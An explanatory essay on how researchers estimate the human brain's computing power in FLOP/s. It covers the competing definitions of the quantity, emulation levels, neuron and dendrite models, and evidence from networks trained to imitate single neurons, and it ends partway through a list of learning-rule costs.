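# Estimating the Brain's Computing Power from Several Weak Lines of Evidence

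## What is being estimated, and why several methods are needed

Brain compute is the computing power associated with matching the human brain. Forecasters have estimated it since the 1970s to guess when machines might equal human intelligence, and researchers who hope to run a copy of a brain on a computer estimate it to learn how large a computer they would need. No instrument measures it, so people estimate it indirectly from the brain's cells, from artificial systems that do part of its work, from its energy use or from the communication between its parts. The research group AI Impacts collects published estimates on its page *Brain performance in FLOPS*. The lowest is a trillion operations per second, and the highest is ten million billion times larger. The group doubts some of the entries, and part of the gap arises because researchers have estimated different things under the same name.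 Much of the rest comes from ignorance about how the brain works.

### Operations, exponents and orders of magnitude

Computers store most non-whole numbers as significant digits plus an exponent that sets the position of the point. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. In the literature, 1e14 means a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, and 4e17 means four times 1e17. According to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), the V100, a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000, could perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4e17.

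With numbers this far apart, it is easier to work with the exponents. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 1e13 becomes 13 and 1e17 becomes 17, and each step of one unit, called an order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The midpoint on this scale is 1e15, a factor of 100 from each number, whereas the ordinary average is about 5e16 and would barely change if the smaller number were a thousand times smaller.

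A computer needs enough memory and fast enough internal connections, as well as fast arithmetic. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons takes about 1e14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top graphics chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic, but it held at most 288 gigabytes. Estimates in FLOP/s rest on the assumption that memory and internal connections are adequate. They also rest on the assumption that enough floating-point arithmetic could perform the same tasks as the brain, whether or not the brain itself does anything resembling it.

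### The parts of the brain that enter the estimates

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. It receives signals from other neurons through fine branches called dendrites and sends signals along a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Modellers often summarise the expected size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes the weights, which is one of the ways the brain learns.

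The human brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) showed that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five female brains, using the same technique, gives 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because the range from 61 to 99 billion spans only about a fifth of an order of magnitude. The range for synapses spans a full order of magnitude, and how much computation each neuron and synapse requires is more uncertain still.

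The brain also has ways of signalling besides spikes and synapses. Neurons release slower-acting chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding tissue, some pairs of cells exchange current directly, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may take part in processing as well as maintenance. Estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about whether a model must include all this.

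### Who wanted the number

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to the question in the early 1970s, while programming a computer to see in stereo. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even that one function, he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His adviser John McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that computers were a million times less powerful than nervous systems, though he thought electronics could close the gap in ten years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 1e14 instructions per second, when the best supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS. *When will computer hardware match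 the human brain?* (1998), also by Moravec, predicted that cheap machines would reach the required level in the 2020s. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts, and Bostrom used brain estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had a different purpose: to find out what it would take to scan a particular brain and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Their report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels that workshop participants found most plausible: 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 1e22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour and 1e25 for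 one that also follows their chemistry. These figures span seven orders of magnitude because the models include different amounts of biological detail.

The most thorough survey is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy as part of its work on when AI systems will be able to do various things that people do. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He warned that his way of finding experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

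### Why enough hardware is not enough

A forecaster in Moravec's style plots computer speed as a rising line and the brain's as a flat one, then finds the year they cross. This method leaves out software, without which a fast computer is useless. Moravec knew this, but he thought computer power was what held AI back. In a 1998 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson challenged this view by asking why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the others, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's machine.

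The hardware half of Moravec's 1998 forecast was fairly accurate. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but by his count a $10,000 chip in 2020 was already as fast as a brain. However, computers using that chip still could not do what a person does.

Machine learning makes the objection more exact. Developers create most of a modern AI system's software by training it rather than writing it by hand. They run the system on a great many examples and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-classifying network that uses about 1e10 FLOP per image but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. (FLOP here counts total operations, while FLOP/s is a rate.) A machine that sustained 1e14 FLOP/s could classify 10,000 images every second but would need more than a day to train the network. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for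 the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training.

In this literature, brain compute means the compute needed to run a system, not to train it. The estimates still bear on training, which consists largely of running the system over and over. For that reason, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis to ask when it might become feasible to train systems of various kinds. But estimating training compute from running compute requires further assumptions, such as how much data is needed, and no study of the brain's hardware can supply them all.

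### Four lines of evidence

- A mechanism estimate starts from the brain's parts. One counts the neurons, the synapses and the signals that pass through them each second, and prices each in operations.
- A vision comparison starts from an artificial system that does part of what the eye or the visual cortex does, and scales its computing cost up to the whole brain.
- An energy bound combines the brain's power use with the physical minimum of energy that it takes to erase information. It yields a ceiling on brain compute and no central figure.
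- A bandwidth estimate infers computing power from the amount of information that the brain moves between its parts per second.

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone, but each depends on something the others can partly do without. A mechanism estimate goes wrong if the modeller leaves out biology that matters or includes biology that doesn't. That mistake wouldn't affect a vision comparison, which is based on how much computation a working artificial system uses. The vision comparison can go wrong if the artificial system does less than the tissue it stands in for, or if visual tissue is unlike the rest of the brain. Physical limits give only an upper bound, but they don't require assumptions about how neurons work. The bandwidth method has had the least scrutiny, and Carlsmith discussed it mainly to prompt further work.

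### Why nobody can check the answer

The most direct way to estimate the brain's computing power would be to build a model of a brain at some level of detail, confirm that it does what the brain does, and count its operations. Neuroscientists cannot do this for any animal. They cannot record all the inputs that reach a single neuron in a living brain, so they cannot say exactly what the neuron does with them. They also cannot record every spike in a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once with enough resolution to detect individual spikes. In mice, calcium imaging now covers about a million neurons of the cortex, but it tracks activity through a fluorescent dye or protein and is usually too slow to separate spikes.

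The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how far off the test is. The worm is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2020 Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system. Five years later, research had advanced but was still far from a full simulation. One of the largest recording efforts that Zanichelli and colleagues describe followed about 150 neurons in the worm's head, at fewer than two measurements a second. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in fine detail inside a virtual body and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical. OpenWorm can show basic locomotion. None of the simulations includes neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules that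 the worm relies on heavily.

In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), Rosen, Gaurav and Yi ran a model of all 302 of the worm's neurons on one neuromorphic chip, a processor whose design borrows from nervous systems. It ran at least 500 times faster than their conventional reference simulation. They also judged the model's accuracy against that simulation, so their result concerns how well a model carries over from one kind of computer to another and doesn't establish how closely either version resembles a living worm.

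Researchers lack data on how the worm's cells behave and don't know which details matter. They already have enough computing power, since an ordinary consumer machine can run a worm simulation. A working model would help show which details matter, because researchers could simplify it step by step and see when it stopped behaving like the worm. But the results might not apply well to people, because most of the worm's neurons appear not to fire spikes.

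Better instruments may not be enough either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscientific methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

Because the evidence is too weak to settle the question, an expert's estimate depends heavily on where they start. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start from simple models that have had some success and want a reason to add complexity. Others start from the full biophysics of the cell and want proof that any detail can be left out. Neither group is likely to get the evidence it wants soon, and the two starting points lead to very different estimates.

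### Stating an answer as a distribution

A neuroscientist can reasonably decline to give a figure, but a forecaster has to give one. The honest way to do this is to assign credences, or degrees of confidence, to the possible answers. Because those answers differ by orders of magnitude, the forecaster spreads the credences over the exponents, which produces a probability distribution on a logarithmic scale. The true figure is equally likely to be above or below the median of this distribution. The 90% interval is usually drawn so that there is a 5% chance the true figure is below it and a 5% chance it is above it.

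The most common choice is a normal curve, or bell curve, with the exponent on the horizontal axis. Besides being convenient, this shape suits mechanism estimates, which multiply several uncertain quantities. On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a normal curve. The argument is weaker when the error from one doubtful assumption outweighs all the others, as the error from the choice of biological detail may well do here.

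Suppose, for illustration, that a curve has a median of 1e15 FLOP/s and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one order of magnitude. The 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side of the median, from 13.36 to 16.64 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 2e13 to 4e16 FLOP/s. The mean in plain FLOP/s is about 1.4e16, fourteen times the median, because a small chance of an enormous value pulls it up. If the standard deviation were two orders of magnitude, the mean would be some 40,000 times the median. The median is therefore the better single number to report for brain compute.

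## Defining the quantity before estimating it

Two people who agree about everything that happens in a brain can still give estimates of its compute that differ by orders of magnitude, because they mean different things by "brain compute." Carlsmith began his project expecting the field to have a standard meaning that he hadn't come across. He ended it thinking that the term has several related meanings, which people easily confuse. The AI Impacts page includes both a figure of 1e25 FLOP/s for simulating the chemistry inside brain cells and an estimate by Eric Drexler, who compared the brain with narrow AI systems and put its "basic functional capacity" below 1e15. The midpoint of 1e25 and 1e15 on a logarithmic scale is 1e20, which is 100,000 times too little to simulate the chemistry and at least 100,000 times more than Drexler's comparisons suggest the brain's functions need. Averaging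 can reduce error when the numbers are estimates of the same quantity, but these are estimates of different quantities, so their average is not an estimate of either.

### Four meanings of brain compute

The simplest definition is the least FLOP/s that would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method, even one unlike the brain's. This minimum is hard to estimate because it depends on how efficient the best possible algorithms are. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge where an old one already stands. A builder can count the bricks in the old bridge to learn how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Paul Christiano, one of the project's technical advisers, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks in a nearly optimal way while using most of its resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate this claim, but if it is right, the minimum for the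 full set of tasks can't be far below what the brain itself uses.

A narrower definition covers only models that perform the tasks in a brain-like way. Neuroscience bears on this more directly, but someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be. A program could preserve the division of work between the brain's two hemispheres and do everything inside each hemisphere by the most efficient method possible. Few people would call that a model of the brain, but it's hard to say where to draw the line. Asking for "the brain's algorithm" doesn't settle the question, because a physical system can have several levels of algorithm at once. Carlsmith's example is the video game Donkey Kong running on a 6502 chip. A program that plays the game "the way the chip does" might copy every transistor, every logic gate, or only the larger circuits that add and compare numbers, and each choice leads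 to a different count of operations. He chose a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, playing roughly the same roles as they do in the brain, and admitted that this standard was somewhat arbitrary. His median estimate for such a model is around 1e15 FLOP/s.

Developers may be unable to discover the most efficient program possible, so the FLOP/s of a system they could find or train is more useful for forecasting when machines will match people. This definition has several versions, including the first such system that people will build, the systems they could build with a given budget and data, and whatever a search as powerful as evolution would find. Carlsmith prefers the first system that people will build because it is most closely connected to forecasts. He thinks comparisons with existing artificial systems bear on it more than estimates from the brain's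 mechanisms do.

Finally, brain compute can mean the FLOP/s needed to emulate the biology. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the compute needed to capture everything a brain does from the compute needed to capture only what matters for computation. Capturing everything includes modeling homeostasis, the work cells do to keep themselves alive and stable, much of which may have no bearing on how well a person reads or plans.

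These quantities can be only partly ranked. The minimum compute for any method can't exceed the other three, because a brain-like model, a trained system and a successful emulation are each one method of doing the tasks. Emulating the biology in full will normally take more compute than running a simpler brain-like model. But a trained system could take more or less compute than a brain-like model, and the definitions don't determine which.

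### How far the level of detail moves the answer

Zanichelli and colleagues define whole brain emulation as a model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The computing power required depends enormously on that level. The figures below are Sandberg and Bostrom's, as reproduced by AI Impacts, for the three levels their workshop favoured. They include two estimates for each level of the year when a $1 million machine would be fast enough, one based on the trend in supercomputers and the other on the slower trend in commodity computers.

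| Level of emulation | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Spikes, connections and the changing state of synapses | 1e18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 1e22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals | 1e25 | 2044 | 2087 |

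For the electrical model, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain's cells into 1e15 compartments and allow 1,000 operations per compartment at each of 10,000 steps a second, which comes to 1e22 operations a second. For the chemical model, they follow 100 substances in each of 1e16 compartments, with 1,000 operations per substance at each of 10,000 steps a second, which comes to 1e25. The table gives 1e18 for spiking networks, but Carlsmith points out that 1e15 connections, at 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second, should give 1e19. This error of one order of magnitude is small compared with the seven between the table's top and bottom rows. The full list of levels covers an even wider range, from 1e15 for a model of whole populations of neurons to 1e43 for one that follows single molecules.

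Once the level of detail is set, we can calculate the required computing power by multiplication. How much detail is necessary is a factual question only after someone has said what the emulation must achieve. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Koene, who had attended the workshop, how much detail an emulation would need. He specified that the emulation must be able to fill a human social role, such as holding down an ordinary job. He chose this criterion to set aside questions of consciousness. Someone who required the emulation to be conscious, or to count as the same person, might reasonably give a different answer.

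### A chip priced by its transistors

Carlsmith uses the V100, the graphics chip whose speed is his benchmark, to show how a mechanism estimate can go wrong. He imagines someone making such an estimate for the chip without knowing how it works. The V100 has about 2e10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, the estimate is 2e10 × 1e9 = 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high, although both counts are correct. The mistake is to assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, because a chip uses many transistors to carry out a single multiplication and many others to store and move data.

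Working simulations have the same kind of overhead. In one project, programmers simulated the 6502 processor transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million ticks a second. The simulated one ran at about a thousand, on a computer whose own clock ran at about a billion. Carlsmith calculates this as a slowdown of roughly a million, though he notes that other emulations may be more efficient.

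The chip example is a reason to take low estimates of brain compute seriously. Neurons and synapses may be the wrong parts to count, just as transistors are, if the brain uses large groups of them to do what a computer could do with a few operations. But the factor of 200,000 is specific to the V100 and can't be applied to the brain. Someone who knew only the chip's transistor count and clock speed couldn't have worked it out. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole arithmetic circuit, and neurons contain smaller working parts of their own, such as ion channels and proteins. An estimate could also be too low if it assigns so little compute to each neuron that the resulting model couldn't do the brain's tasks.

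The example also suggests a test, proposed by Christiano, that any definition of computing power should give the correct speed for a computer whose speed is known. A definition based on simulating the smallest parts fails this test. So does one based on the fewest FLOP/s needed to do whatever the computer is doing, because the computer may be running a wasteful program. Carlsmith finds more promise in a definition based on the most demanding useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could get the machine to do, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the V100. For the brain, however, it is unclear what counts as programming. Teaching someone by conversation presumably counts and rebuilding their neurons into a different device presumably doesn't, but Carlsmith leaves the cases in between unresolved.

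### Enough and required

If one operation per tick is enough to simulate a transistor, then 2e19 FLOP/s is enough to do anything a V100 does. The figure is wrong only if someone reads it as the minimum required.

One working system that runs within a budget would prove the budget sufficient, but proving it necessary would require ruling out every program that needs less computing power, including those nobody has thought of. A failed attempt to use less doesn't prove necessity, because the fault may lie in that particular program. Carlsmith notes that this asymmetry runs through his whole study, and he words his conclusions to fit it. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required, and he thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough, which doesn't mean that the brain "runs at" 1e15.

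The difference matters to forecasters tracking hardware improvements. If matching the brain required 1e15 FLOP/s, it could not happen before machines that fast existed. If 1e15 FLOP/s is merely enough, a slower machine with better software might do it sooner.

Two different estimates of a sufficient budget can also both be correct, unlike two conflicting measurements of the same quantity. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, then so is 1e17. The lower figure is more informative, which affects how a forecaster should combine the two.

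### What else the question has to fix

Defining the quantity starts with choosing a set of tasks. Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, usually with a time limit. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and producing, within a week, a review as good as an average reviewer's. Time limits are essential because FLOP/s is a rate, and a slow computer can often finish the same work eventually. A machine does not have to be conscious to match the brain under this definition. If a task needs a body, only the brain's share of the work counts.

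Leaving some tasks out could lower the requirement, though perhaps by less than one would expect. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. A very small number of people are born without one, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. If computation were proportional to neuron count, a machine meant for purely intellectual work might need only a fifth as much, a reduction of just 0.7 of an order of magnitude. But the cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, so its share of the computation may be well below 80%. Skills such as calligraphy or neurosurgery may also depend on it.

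Numerical precision has an effect of similar size. Computers can usually perform more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so a budget in 16-bit operations is easier to meet than the same budget in 64-bit operations. Some of the figures in Carlsmith's work on the brain's energy use assume 8-bit numbers.

Whether the operations are sparse or dense can matter much more. Suppose that a synapse receives one spike a second and that a simulation advances in steps of a millisecond. A sparse program does arithmetic for the synapse only when a spike arrives, which takes one operation a second, while a dense program updates it at every step, which takes 1,000. In giving probabilities for his neuron-by-neuron model, Carlsmith assumes that sparse operations are available. Graphics chips are fastest on dense blocks of numbers, so a chip with an advertised speed of 1e15 FLOP/s might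 be far too slow to run a model that needs 1e15 sparse operations a second.

Memory raises a subtler problem, because a program can often use less of it by doing more arithmetic, or the reverse. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. A machine with a giant table of precomputed answers, on the other hand, would need hardly any arithmetic. Carlsmith therefore assumes enough memory and communication to keep the arithmetic units busy, but not enough for such a table. This assumption may be too simple, because much of the brain's hardware might serve to store and look up memories, as Marblestone told Open Philanthropy. The brain keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its processing, whereas a conventional computer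 might need many extra operations to find and update the same information.

### A question precise enough to forecast

With these choices made, a forecaster can ask:

> What is the fewest FLOP/s a computer would need, given the right software, to perform every cognitive task that a typical adult human brain can perform, at least as well and as fast?

The quantity to estimate is a number of 16-bit operations, and the hardware can skip any that a sparse program doesn't need. The machine has ample memory and internal connections, but it cannot rely on a giant table of stored answers. The program may otherwise work in any way, and the count excludes the work of finding or training the software.

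The forecaster can give, for each budget, a credence that it would be enough. Since any budget above a sufficient one is also sufficient, these credences can never fall as the budget grows, and together they form a cumulative probability distribution for the minimum sufficient budget. Carlsmith's two conclusions, more than 50% at 1e15 FLOP/s and more than 90% at 1e21, amount to two points on such a distribution, although he didn't specify 16-bit arithmetic. For his neuron-by-neuron model, the probabilities he gives for budgets below 1e15 add up to only about 45%. This is consistent with his conclusions because such a model is only one way a computer might do the brain's tasks.

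## Estimating from neurons and synapses

Anyone making a mechanism estimate has to decide how much of a cell's internal activity to include. Carlsmith limits this with an idea he first encountered through Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to the project. A process inside a cell can affect how the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore leave out the cell's other internal details.

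On this approach, the brain's compute has three parts: ordinary signalling by spikes, learning, and every other kind of signalling. Ordinary signalling takes compute to work out both the effect of each spike that arrives at a synapse and when the receiving neuron fires.

### Pricing a spike at a synapse

The cost at the synapses is a product of three numbers:

> synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

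The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. The average firing rate of its neurons is less certain. Neurons can briefly exceed 100 spikes a second, and Bostrom assumed an average of 100 in his 1998 estimate of 1e17 operations per second. Recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

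The brain's energy supply sets a firmer limit on firing rates. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. His estimate rose to 0.94 when he used assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses, and he found that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on a range of 0.1 to 1, which means that between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses every second.

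The simplest assumption is that each of those spikes takes one FLOP to model. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a model need only add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition doesn't need high precision. Estimates of the information held in a synapse's strength range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition.

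A single addition leaves out some known details. A synapse releases its chemical on only some spikes, and the probability varies from below 0.1 to above 0.9 between synapses. Christiano thought this randomness would take little computation to imitate by sampling from a simple distribution, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain uses it in more complicated ways. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over several milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and close. Rahul Sarpeshkar, who has written on brain-like electronics, allows 40 FLOPs per spike for this. Carlsmith takes 100 as his high figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and allows for details he may have missed.

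The low inputs multiply to 1e13 FLOP/s and the high ones to 1e17. The synapse count and the firing rate each account for one of the four orders of magnitude between these estimates. The other two come from the number of FLOP assumed per spike, which depends on a judgement about how much a model can leave out.

### Working out when a neuron fires

Neurons may account for a significant share of the computation, even though synapses outnumber them by a thousand to one or more. The estimate above counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while a simulation may have to check whether each neuron is about to fire at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second. The total numbers of synapse and neuron updates are then roughly equal, so the neurons' share depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith compares several models, using operation counts that Izhikevich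 published for the second and third in this table.

| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1,000,000 | about 1e17 |

The threshold unit is the artificial neuron used in modern machine learning. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Its output represents a neuron's average firing rate over a short period, so the model ignores the timing of individual spikes.

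Izhikevich's model produces individual spikes using two linked equations, one for the cell's voltage and one for a slower process that pulls the voltage back down. It can reproduce common firing patterns of real neurons that the simplest spiking models can't, such as firing more slowly as a steady input continues.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, tracks the electric currents through different kinds of ion channel in the membrane. It needs more equations and much shorter time steps. Izhikevich has claimed that his two equations are equivalent to a class of such models after a change of coordinates. Dong Song, another expert Carlsmith consulted, thought that many of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are redundant.

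Carlsmith treats 1e15 as a reasonable default and 1e17 as more than the brain's tasks are likely to need. Even the lower figures could be too high if a program doesn't have to check every neuron at every step. Christiano suggested letting inputs accumulate and then calculating a stretch of output at once. Sarpeshkar appears to count a millisecond of Hodgkin-Huxley arithmetic only when a neuron spikes. At one spike a second, counting this way would reduce the table's last figure from 1e17 to about 1e14.

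### How well simple models predict real neurons

If a model that needs little computation can predict when a neuron will fire, the extra detail in a more demanding model may be unnecessary. One simple spiking model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex) and 82% of those of an interneuron, a cell that acts mostly on its neighbours. No model could predict every spike, because a real neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice, so 60% is a better result than it seems. In rats performing a memory task, Song and colleagues predicted the output of one region of the hippocampus from its recorded inputs with about 95% accuracy.

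These results may not carry over to the rest of the brain. In many of the experiments, researchers kept the neuron in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. It's also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a program that predicts the sounds, pauses and changes of volume in a conversation quite well but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

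Small circuits with a known function offer a better test. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce the rhythms that drive its muscles, and single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models, which treat each cell as one point, can reproduce those rhythms. In simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm, so a working model needn't match each cell exactly. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, cautions that most models fail to reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation. The circuit may also be unrepresentative, because circuits that simple models can't reproduce are less likely to appear in a list of modelling successes.

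### The cost of dendrites

None of the three models in the table includes dendrites. Yet dendrites can combine signals before they reach the cell body, and they produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendritic spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body.

Amodei offered Carlsmith a reason to think that modeling dendrites nevertheless takes little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites adds them and passes the total through one non-linear function, such as a threshold. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, this takes 1,010 FLOPs. Now suppose the dendrites have ten branches, each of which adds 100 of the inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way. The branches take 1,100 FLOPs and the cell body 20, for a total of 1,120. Because dendrites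 form a branching tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs, so including dendrites can increase the computation about elevenfold at most.

However, this argument assumes that the model adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each synapse receives one spike a second and the model does arithmetic only for spikes, it performs on average one addition per millisecond. The neuron without dendrites then needs 11 FLOPs per millisecond, nearly all of them for the function. A hundred branches that had to update every millisecond would add another 1,100, so the neuron would need about 100 times as many FLOPs. Dendrites therefore add little to an estimate that already counts every synapse at every step, but they could add a lot to Carlsmith's.

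### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The main evidence for a much higher estimate comes from an attempt to measure a neuron's complexity by training artificial networks to imitate it. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes this work, which Beniaguev did with Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed spikes through more than a thousand synapses into a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex. They then trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and when the cell would fire.

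The network needed five to eight layers, mainly because of NMDA receptors, which are synaptic receptors whose effect depends on the voltage already present in that part of the dendrite. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a seven-layer version from a 2020 preprint. This network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911, meaning that, given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it would pick out the one with the spike 99.11% of the time. A network can reach this score and still raise many false alarms, because spikes are so rare.

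The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers together take about 3.4 million of each. The whole network performs nearly 1e7 multiply-add pairs per millisecond of the neuron's activity, or nearly 1e10 per second. If each pair counts as two FLOPs, simulating one neuron takes about 2e10 FLOP/s and simulating 1e11 neurons takes about 2e21 FLOP/s, four orders of magnitude above the top of Carlsmith's range.

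This figure is the computation used by one network that worked, and a better design might need less. Beniaguev and his colleagues expected this and released their data so that others could try. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model with a small set of internal variables that fade at different speeds. These variables hold a memory of recent input, so the model doesn't have to reprocess that input at every step. It predicted spikes as accurately as the earlier network, with about 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of around 10 million. A variant that first groups neighbouring synapses into branches needed 8,000.

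If the variant uses each parameter about once per millisecond, roughly as the larger network does, it needs about 2e7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e18 FLOP/s for the brain. This conversion from parameters to operations is rough, but it implies that most of the original compute estimate came from the choice of network. The lower estimate is still about twenty times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Both totals may also be too high for other reasons. Multiplying by 1e11 treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, but about half of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. Both models also reproduce the exact timing of spikes, but the brain may often depend only on how many spikes a neuron fires over a longer period.

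More fundamentally, imitating a neuron can take more computation than the neuron's own work requires. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing neurons directly by teaching a real cortical neuron a task that a network of this size can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for high estimates of the brain's computing power. Christiano was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

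The totals could also be too low, because a living cell may behave in more complicated ways than the simulation the networks imitate. None of this work includes learning.

### Learning

So far, the synaptic weights and firing rules have stayed fixed. But brains can also learn new tasks, so a complete estimate has to include the computation needed for learning.

The slowest changes in the brain add almost nothing to the computation it needs. An adult human brain grows at most a few hundred neurons a day. In one study, adult mice lost and regrew only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit, in two weeks. Synapses receive at least 1e13 spikes every second, so even a large calculation for each new neuron and each spine lost or regrown would barely change the total.

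Changes in synaptic weights are faster, and some depend on the timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds. Carlsmith collected rough costs for several theories of how they work:

- Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs.
- Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, costs about twice as much as running the same network without learning. Researchers disagree about whether the brain could do anything like it.
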